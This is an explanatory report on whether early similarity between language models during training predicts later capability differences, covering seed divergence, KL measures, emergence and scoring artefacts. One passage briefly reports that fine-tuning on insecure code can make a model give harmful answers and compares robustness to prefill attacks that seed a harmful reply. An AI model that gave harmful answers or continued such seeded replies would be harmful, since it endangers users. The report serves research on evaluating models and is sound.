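# Early behavioural similarity and later capability differences in AI models

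## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next, given the text so far. Its abilities arise during training rather than being written in by its developers. They develop unevenly, and some appear late. Two models can therefore behave alike while they are small, or early in training, and later differ in what they can do. This report asks whether an observer can learn anything about the later difference from the early similarity, and whether something other than behaviour, such as the models' internal structure, is more informative.

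Developers have a financial reason to ask this question. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It is too expensive to train several full-size candidates and keep the best one, so developers choose between candidates based on cheap trials or the first part of an expensive run.

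People who test models for dangerous abilities have another reason to ask this question. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models "before and during training" where appropriate, a commitment that *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes company policies that also provide for tests during training and set conditions for halting development. But a test halfway through training measures the model only at that point. If the half-trained model resembles a harmless predecessor, the tester needs to know how well that resemblance predicts the finished model's capabilities. This is especially important because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

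### Training, in outline

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. At the start the weights are random. At each step of training the model receives a batch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token at every position. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the right tokens would have received more probability. (Some models learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of next ones. The principle is the same.)

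The pre-training loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives an error of 3 bits.

A training run is one complete training of one model, from random starting weights to the last step. Much of the research on this question uses a family of models released by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) in *Pythia*. Each run has about 143,000 steps of roughly 2.1 million tokens, some 300 billion tokens in all. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights at one point in the run) for each model: one at the random start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every 1,000th step. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through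 the run. Studies use "early" to mean anything from the first few steps to the first third of a run, so their results are hard to compare without checking which meaning each one uses.

The seed, the scale and the recipe determine how a training run turns out. The seed is a number that determines the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Scale is the number of parameters in the model (in practice, its weights), together with the amount of data and computation used to train it. The recipe is everything else the developers choose: the data sources, the architecture and the training settings. After this long first stage, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it more briefly on narrower material to adapt it to a task or a style of answering.

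### Three comparisons under one question

"Two models that looked alike early" can describe three quite different pairs.

The two models being compared may share a training recipe and a scale and differ only in the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection built for this comparison, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A later difference in ability between two such runs is due to chance. Early behavioural similarity would be useful here if it could identify which run will fail.

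Two models may also have the same small scale but different recipes. Developers ordinarily face this situation, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it with 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 sets of training data, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 seeds. A later difference between two such models may come from their recipes, but some of it will be seed noise. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes, so a one-point lead in a single pair of runs is very weak evidence that one recipe is better.

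In the remaining case, the models differ in scale and the observer compares them at the same early stage. The Pythia models suit this comparison because all of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order. But "the same stage" is ambiguous. At step 1,000, the smallest and largest Pythia models have been trained on identical text, but the largest has used about 170 times as much computation, because training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Matching the two models on computation or loss would pair different checkpoints. The observer expects the two to end up unequal and wants to learn from the small model whether the large one will later gain an ability that neither has yet.

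An answer for one of these pairs does not carry over to the others. For example, runs with different seeds could almost always stay similar while runs with different recipes diverge. A finding about seeds would then mislead someone choosing between datasets.

### What counts as behaving alike

Behavioural similarity is how alike two models' outputs are on a stated set of inputs, by a stated measure. Both the inputs and the measure matter, since the common measures can give conflicting results for the same two models.

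Equal average loss is the coarsest form of behavioural similarity. Suppose a text has two positions, each with only two possible tokens. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, and model B does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.32 bits, but they favour different tokens at both positions.

An equal benchmark score, the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test, has the same weakness. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the answers of many models on two hard multiple-choice tests. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions, and the best models, with accuracy above 60%, differed on 16% to 38%. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would disagree on at least 42% of questions, so the best models share more answers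 than chance alone would give. The result shows that models with similar scores can disagree on many questions, but not that the errors of strong models are independent.

Agreement item by item looks like the remedy, and it is a better measure, but raw agreement rises with accuracy for no interesting reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, discuss a correction called error consistency. If two models have accuracies *a* and *b*, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the items. One subtracts this from the observed share and divides by the most that could remain:

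error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two unrelated models at 90% accuracy agree in this sense on 82% of items and score zero. Goel and colleagues fault the measure for counting two different wrong answers as agreement and for ignoring confidence. If one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51, they are nearly identical but choose differently. Models at 99 to 1 and 51 to 49 choose the same option, although their probabilities are far apart.

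The measure that uses the whole set of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two models *p* and *q* facing the same preceding text, it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [ *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *s*. It gives the extra loss, on average, from predicting with *q* when the tokens really come from *p*. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it generally changes if one swaps *p* and *q*. Models A and B above, with their equal losses, have a KL divergence of 1.2 bits at each position.

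*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives reference points for judging whether a difference between models is small, in bits per byte of text. At the end of training, Pythia models of 410 million parameters with different seeds were about 0.1 apart. Pythia models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 apart, fine-tuning moved a model by a median of 0.40, and randomly chosen models from across all families differed by 2.2. The figure for seeds is a little low because the researchers left out two runs whose loss had spiked during training.

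A falling loss does not guarantee a falling divergence either. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the average KL divergence between runs that differ only in seed. From roughly step 256 to step 2,000, the runs grew less alike even though every one of them was improving. The paper also explains why they did not rely on correlation, another common measure. Two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly over all tokens, so their KL divergence is small, but the tiny irregularities in their predictions are unrelated, so their correlation is near zero.

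Untrained models behave alike, and models that guess also get similar test scores, which is the biggest measurement problem for this question. Two models that guess on a test with four options per question will both score about 25%, because the test cannot measure differences in ability below chance level. If their guesses are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the questions on average. This is the agreement expected by chance, so their error consistency is zero. Two models that score 25% may also differ in how much they know. A model that knows the answers to 2% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 26.5%, but on a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points either way, so a model that has begun to learn is hard to tell apart from one that only guesses. This problem is common among small models. On four of the eight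 tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of every size performed no better than chance.

A model's tendency to favour certain answers can also make scores above the floor harder to interpret. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and estimates how much of each score is associated with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "No". Two models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but removing the estimated contribution of the answer categories moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

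### Behaviour, capability and internal structure

Behaviour is a model's output on the inputs that have been tried. A capability is reliable success at a defined task, including after a stated amount of prompting (the wording and examples in the request) or fine-tuning. A single answer, right or wrong, does not settle whether a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a usable formal definition, under which a model has a capability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention in the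 model's workings can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through further training.

One of the two models at 25% may lack the ability, while the other has it but fails because of the test's format. A little fine-tuning would distinguish them, but with a lot of it both would learn the ability, so the amount has to be stated.

Internal structure means the weights, the representations (the patterns of activity that an input produces in the layers) and the algorithms by which the model gets from input to output. Two models can give the same outputs and still differ internally. In the simplest case, renumbering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Two networks can also reach the same answers by different algorithms. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*,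 a survey of measures, explain that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but models with the same outputs may have quite different representations. They add that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy. Differences tend to show up on unfamiliar inputs. A structural difference that no current test exposes is the obvious candidate for an early sign of later divergence, though not every such difference need matter.

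### What it would take for early likeness to predict anything

Suppose an observer has two models that look alike early and wants to know whether they will stay close. The observer has already chosen a task, a point in training and a margin that counts as close, and starts with a 50% estimate that they will. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 95% of pairs that stay close look alike early, as do 80% of pairs that later diverge. Out of 200 pairs, half of each kind, 95 + 80 = 175 look alike early, and 95 of those 175, or 54%, stay close. Seeing the early likeness therefore raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 54%.

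If the second figure is also 95%, then 190 of the 200 pairs look alike early, 95 of them stay close, and the observer remains at 50%. The likeness is real and common, and worthless as a forecast. What counts is the ratio of the two figures, by which one multiplies the starting odds:

odds after = odds before × P(alike early | stay close) / P(alike early | diverge)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that two models will end up with similar capabilities. For early behavioural similarity to raise that chance to 90%, it must be nine times as common among pairs whose capabilities stay similar as among pairs whose capabilities diverge. If 95% of the pairs that stay similar look alike early, no more than about 11% of the diverging pairs can.

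An early difference between two models can be more informative than an early similarity. In the first example, fewer pairs look different early than look similar, but only 5 of the 25 that look different stay close. Seeing a difference therefore lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that a pair will stay close from 50% to 20%.

Starting odds also matter, and they differ between the three comparisons. If nine in ten pairs of runs with the same recipe and different seeds stay close, a forecaster who always predicts "close" will be right 90% of the time without looking at either model. Early likeness, at the ratio in the first example, raises that to 91%. If a study reports only how often similar-looking runs ended up similar, early likeness will look like a good predictor, even though the high rate comes almost entirely from the shared recipe. Working out what the likeness itself adds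 requires records of pairs that diverged, to see how often they had looked alike beforehand. What it adds also depends on the measure. Near the floor of a test, almost every pair looks alike, so the share that looked alike early is close to 100% both for pairs that later diverge and for pairs that stay close. A finer measure helps only if it lowers that share more for the diverging pairs than for the pairs that stay close.

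## The early course of training in language models

Early similarity can help predict later capability differences only if models that end up different often differ early in training. Researchers can check this by comparing the models' outputs at many checkpoints. These comparisons show that language models start out alike. They first learn how often each word occurs, and then learn to use the preceding words. Model size and random seed start to affect their outputs after that.

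### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Researchers describe the early stages of training by comparing neural networks with n-gram models, an older kind of language model based on word counts. To estimate the chance that "tea" follows "green", a bigram model (*n* = 2) divides the number of times "green tea" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "green" occurs. A unigram model (*n* = 1) uses no context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A 5-gram model uses the preceding four words. N-gram models are poor at language, but comparing a network with them helps show how much context it uses. For example, if a network's probabilities closely follow those of a unigram model, the network is making almost no use of context.

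In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) had compared several seeds of one small model with n-gram models in this way. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight runs of an older design, GPT-2, on a different dataset. They also trained 18 small models, with six seeds for each of three architectures, and gave all three architectures the same text at the same steps. One was the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

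The test material was more than 110,000 words in sentences from the web, chosen so that the passages did not occur in any model's training data. For each word, the researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability that a checkpoint gave it. They then asked how well three simple quantities, which they call heuristics, could reproduce that number:

- the word's frequency in the training data (its unigram probability);
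- its 5-gram probability, with a fallback to shorter sequences where the full one never occurs;
- its similarity in meaning to the context. Standard software represents each word as a list of numbers, such that words used in similar ways have similar lists, and the researchers compared the word's list with the average list for the preceding words.

For every checkpoint they fitted an equation of the form

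log P(word) ≈ *a* × log frequency + *b* × log 5-gram probability + *c* × similarity + constant

so that the weights *a*, *b* and *c* describe how the model's predictions relate to each heuristic at that moment. In the first phase, *a* climbs steeply from about zero and *c* rises with it, while *b* stays flat or dips slightly below zero. In the second phase *a* falls and *b* rises sharply. In the third, the weights change more slowly and begin to settle. All the models went through the phases in this order, although the timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the two sizes of GPT-2 showed the reverse.

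The paper reports that the heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour, meaning the variance across words, within one checkpoint, in the probability of the word that actually came next. The fit peaks at 86% to 98%, depending on the model, when word frequency has the strongest influence and the model is closest to being a table of word frequencies. It then drops sharply and levels off, staying above 50% even in the largest models. The interesting abilities probably lie in the unexplained variance. The fit fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, during the phase when they began to outscore the smaller ones on benchmarks.

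Michaelov and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two sets of predictions from their own 18 models from step 80 of 4,000 onwards, even between different architectures. Most of this similarity could come from the heuristics alone. If the heuristics accounted for 90% of the variance in each of two models' predictions, with the same weights, the two sets of predictions would correlate at 0.9 even if they were otherwise unrelated.

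### How far apart the seeds are at each stage

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much models differ by tracking the KL divergence between Pythia runs with different seeds, using five runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. The divergence went through four phases.

In the *uniform phase*, up to about step 16, the similarity between runs hardly changes, probably because the training algorithm's first adjustments are tiny and the models' predictions stay nearly even across tokens. In the *sharp-convergence phase*, from about step 16 to step 256, the runs quickly become more alike as each one learns the frequencies of the tokens. These frequencies are nearly the same in any large sample of the training data, so runs with different seeds learn nearly the same predictions. In the *sharp-divergence phase*, up to about step 2,000, the runs become less alike as each begins to use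 context in its own way. In the *slow-reconvergence phase*, which lasts for the rest of training, runs of the larger models gradually become more alike again.

As the models enter the last phase, their ability to use distant context jumps. The researchers measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it can see 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. Earlier work ties this jump to induction heads, which are attention heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two events happen at about the same time.

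The first three phases take up 1.4% of a Pythia run. At step 256, two runs with different seeds are about as similar as they ever are early in training, but this similarity reflects only that both have learned the same word frequencies.

Benchmark answers follow a similar course, but later. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with different seeds on two science tests. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency but compares the chosen answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were just beginning to give non-random answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They also compared each run with its own final checkpoint and found agreement of only about 0.5 at step 1,000. A run's answers at that step were therefore closer to those of another seed than to those of its own final checkpoint,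 which makes them a poor basis for forecasting what either run will become.

The smallest models hardly reconverge. They end training about as far apart as they began, which is not very far, because untrained models are close together on this measure. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable set of predictions. In *How a model got its weights*, an essay on training dynamics, Trott speculates in more detail that even tiny models can learn simple word statistics, so all seeds converge early. On this view, they diverge when they start to generalise in slightly different ways, and only the larger ones later arrive at the same general account of the language. This fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that small models continue to rely more on word frequency, but neither study tests the explanation.

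The learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm adjusts the weights at each step, rises during the same early steps in which the sharpest changes occur, making those changes harder to interpret. Pythia's learning rates also differ between some of the model sizes. This cannot fully explain the effect of size, because the three smallest models share the same rate and still differ in how far their seeds converge.

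Predictions converge much sooner for some words than for others. Until about step 256 the type of word makes little difference, since no model is using context. After that, the seeds still agree fairly well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "of" and "she", but their predictions diverge for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the predictions are further apart at the end of training than before it began. An average over ordinary text therefore overstates how alike two models are. Much of the text consists of function words, whereas questions about facts usually depend on names and other content words.

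The pattern also appears, at least in part, on other tests and in another kind of model. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when models had to choose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They also found the last two phases in a family of models that fill in hidden words, which has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000. Trott reports a similar course in Pythia models' preferences between phrasings such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Models trained from different seeds converged after 0.5 to 1 billion tokens and then diverged for a time, and the larger models converged again.

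### The stage at which small models stop

Models of different sizes diverge in another way, with the smaller model remaining at a stage that the larger one moves past. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed six models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same data. It measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

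They wanted to find text that small models predict better than large ones. This turned out to be difficult. When they replaced words in ordinary text with random ones, the larger models still predicted the result better, even when every token was random. False answers to test questions did not work either. They therefore generated the text automatically, by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model:

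*p*′(*x*) ∝ max(0, *p*<sub>small</sub>(*x*) − *p*<sub>large</sub>(*x*))

Choosing each next token *x* from *p*′ yields text to which the small model assigns a higher probability than the large one does. The text was grammatical and fluent but made little sense. In one passage, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep.

Xia and colleagues then measured the perplexity of these passages at successive checkpoints in training. For the smallest model it fell and stayed low. For the larger models it also fell at first, but later rose again as they learned that such text is unlikely. Two of the models were used to generate the passages, so the method guaranteed the difference between them. It did not guarantee the early improvement they shared, or the behaviour of the three models of intermediate size, which played no part in generating the text but whose results were ordered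 by size. Models from another family, trained on different data, ranked the passages in the same way at the end of training.

The same thing happened with individual tokens. On some tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse after the first tenth of training. On those same tokens, larger models first got worse and then improved. An observer who had only the smaller model's record would have seen the first half of the larger models' curve and could easily have predicted the wrong direction for the rest. In contrast, the tokens that the smaller model had finished learning by that point, mostly function words and punctuation, were also settled in the larger ones. (The criteria for these trends covered only about 60% of the tokens.)

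Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that a model's loss indicates how far it has progressed. When they plotted behaviour against perplexity instead of computation, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped, except for the generated passages. A small model is therefore a fair guide to the early part of a larger model's training, but not to how far the larger model will eventually progress.

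### What a shared beginning is worth to a forecaster

Nearly every model passes through a stage of learning word frequencies. At that stage, pairs of models that later diverge probably look alike almost as often as pairs that stay close, so their similarity barely changes an observer's estimate of whether they will diverge. Similarity at this stage is still useful for detecting faults, since a run's failure to learn even word frequencies would be an obvious sign of one.

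This is an inference from how common the early likeness is. None of these studies measured how alike pairs of models were early on and then checked which pairs came to differ in a particular ability. The details of the common path could still be informative. For example, the timing of the phases and the weights on the heuristics differed between model sizes. However, the reversed timing in GPT-2 suggests that a rule learned from one family of models may fail in another.

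Most of the evidence also concerns how fairly small models predict words. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and the largest model in the work on seeds had 410 million parameters. A conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in starting weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants had different output distributions but grew more similar over training, which agrees with the late reconvergence of the larger Pythia models.

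*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks other than word prediction in nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The skills appeared in a consistent order across the models, with composite skills depending on simpler ones. The common path therefore extends beyond word statistics, which makes early similarity between two models even less distinctive, since other models also acquire the same first few skills. The shared order also does not show how far along the sequence each model will get.

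### Late switches between shallow and general solutions

All these accounts describe training as forward progress, whether fast or slow, a view that smooth averages can encourage. Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual pieces of text can suddenly rise or fall while the overall loss declines smoothly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a preprint by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports similar shifts in how a model solves a problem, which continue long after the early phases.

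One study examined two families of models with public checkpoints, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). In each of its six prompt-based tests, a tempting shortcut conflicted with the correct solution.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow response | General response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Texts with swapped labels, such as praise marked "negative" | The usual label | The swapped label |
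| Repeated answers | Problems that all happen to have the same answer | That answer again | The correct answer |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 4 | The correct answer |
| Truth | Claims that are plainly true or plainly false, then a surprising one | What sounds true | What is true |
| Intuition | A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, and no examples | The tempting answer | The correct answer |
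| Persona | About 90 to 100 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure | Facts left unconnected | The person's identity, and further facts about them |

On the successive-answers test with simple arithmetic, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its results on ten ordinary benchmarks remained stable throughout pre-training. At the middle checkpoint, the model continued the pattern in the examples instead of calculating the answer, though it could evidently still subtract. Every question in this test presents the same choice between continuing the pattern and calculating, so one change in the model's preference is enough to flip all its answers.

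The researchers considered several other explanations for the swings. Noise in the testing would presumably have disturbed the ordinary benchmarks too. Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual change look sudden, but the swings remained when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. The training algorithm might also have been bouncing between neighbouring settings of the weights. To test this, they trained a checkpoint for one more step with much larger adjustments than usual, and its answers barely changed. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

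The researchers suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. They tested part of this explanation by continuing to train a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on selected data. The model kept pattern-matching or kept using the general solution, depending on which the data was chosen to favour. This supports a role for recent data, but the experiment was small and used a single test.

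Larger models reached the general solutions more often. On one letter-counting test, OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pre-training, while the 32-billion-parameter model repeatedly gained and lost the ability. A checkpoint's result on one test did not predict its results on others well. Across checkpoints, results on two sets of film reviews, both with flipped labels, correlated at only 0.43, and results on film reviews were almost unrelated to those on topic classification.

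Fine-tuning does not remove the differences between checkpoints. The researchers fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more inclined to give harmful answers and others slightly less. The researchers also gave the same further training to two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, one that did well across their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion). After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training, the earlier one was also more robust to attacks in which a user writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue (53% against 21%). The researchers picked these two for their contrast, so the gaps are probably larger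 than those between a random pair of checkpoints.

These two checkpoints came from the same run, with the same seed and recipe. Differences of this size between two separate models, each tested at one checkpoint, may therefore be weak evidence that the models differ. In a hypothetical case, model A finds the general solution at 70% of its checkpoints and model B at 30%, and the two models switch between solutions independently. Comparing one checkpoint from each would correctly rank A ahead 49% of the time, show a tie 42% of the time, and rank B ahead 9% of the time. With five well-separated checkpoints from each model, the ranking would be correct about 85% of the time.

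The spacing of the checkpoints matters for the same reason. Wen and colleagues write in another version of the study that "everything looks great if you only sample a few checkpoints." OLMo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints, while Apertus has a little over 40. Studies of early training usually double the interval between checkpoints as training proceeds, which gives fine detail at the start and very little at the end. The last two checkpoints that Fehlauer and colleagues compared are about 134 billion tokens apart. The collapse and recovery in OLMo 3 took 40 billion tokens, so an episode of that length could fall entirely between those two checkpoints.

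## How abilities appear as models grow

The swings in OLMo 3 happened within single training runs. Researchers have argued for longer about sudden jumps between model sizes, where the small models in a family all fail a task and the large ones succeed. If these jumps are real, researchers can learn little from equal failure among small models about which of them would succeed at a larger scale. If the jumps come from how researchers score the answers, a better scoring method might show the difference while the models are still small.

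### The claim of emergence

Most later work uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a plot of score against scale, results stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. Researchers also use the word more broadly, for a capability that appears over a short range of scale or training after a long stretch with no visible progress.

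One of Wei and colleagues' examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. It covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on both the task and the model family, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

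Another example is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM later rose above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The earlier chance-level scores did not show what the design could do at a larger scale.

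### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

Many of these jumps may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for example as (*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup> with a negative exponent *α*. With natural logarithms, the probability of getting one token right is then

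*p* = exp(−loss)

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a point is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
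| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Most of the rise in the score comes after the model gets more than half the tokens right. A model that improves from two correct tokens in ten to five has learned a lot, but its chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right has risen only from about one in ten million to one in a thousand. It will still score zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time. The threshold disappears on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of the score is ten times the logarithm of *p*, the probability of getting each token right.

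Real errors are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. For instance, a missed carry in a sum can make two digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely correct than *p*<sup>*L*</sup> predicts, but the curve can keep its general shape.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by giving GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and scoring the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers stayed flat and then jumped as the models grew. Under token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily. With larger test sets, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. However, only four model sizes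 were available, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four sizes are too few to locate a jump precisely or to rule out one between them.

Their wider survey of BIG-Bench included a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the cases on it were measured by either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability. This share is weaker evidence that the choice of metric produces the jumps if most of the tests use those two metrics anyway. Rescoring the same models was a more direct check. On tasks where LaMDA showed a jump in the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the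 grade from 0 to 1, but the squared gap between that probability and 1 only falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell steadily with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Jumps are also likely to appear by accident, because BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family to compare.

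The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already measured loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, and found that it fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this was enough, because a smoothly falling loss did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise. For arithmetic, the exact-match calculation can predict that scale, because the length of the answer is known and the accuracy per token can be extrapolated. It is harder to apply to a reasoning problem with an unknown number of steps. The jump also still matters to someone using the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that large models may have genuinely emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns only some of the reported ones.

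### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden changes but not others. Those it does not explain include sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during a single training run.

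Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such transitions in Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used four tasks, including continuing a repeated sequence and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. For each task they recorded the probability of a single correct token. This removes the main source of artificial jumps in the exact-match argument, which is having to get several tokens right. The probability still stayed very low for much of training, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next, usually within 1,000 steps. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and in the smaller models the random seed affected whether it happened at all.

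The researchers compared the checkpoints just before and just after a jump. They ran the earlier model with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads replaced by those from the later one, so that the heads drew information from different tokens while the model's weights stayed the same. This recovered most of the later model's performance. The jump therefore depended on a change in which tokens the heads drew information from, and the way answers were scored does not explain that change.

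The curves alone would be weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because a probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without visibly moving on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, even though its logarithm has covered half the distance to certainty. Some of the flat stretch before a jump could therefore contain progress that the plot doesn't show. But the same study also included a one-layer network trained on an artificial task, and its loss, which is already logarithmic, stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply.

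Sudden gains in ability during training may also help explain sudden gains between model sizes. If larger models usually gain an ability earlier in training, most large models will have it by the end and many small ones will not. A plot of finished models would then show the ability appearing with scale, even though each model that has it acquired it at a particular point in training.

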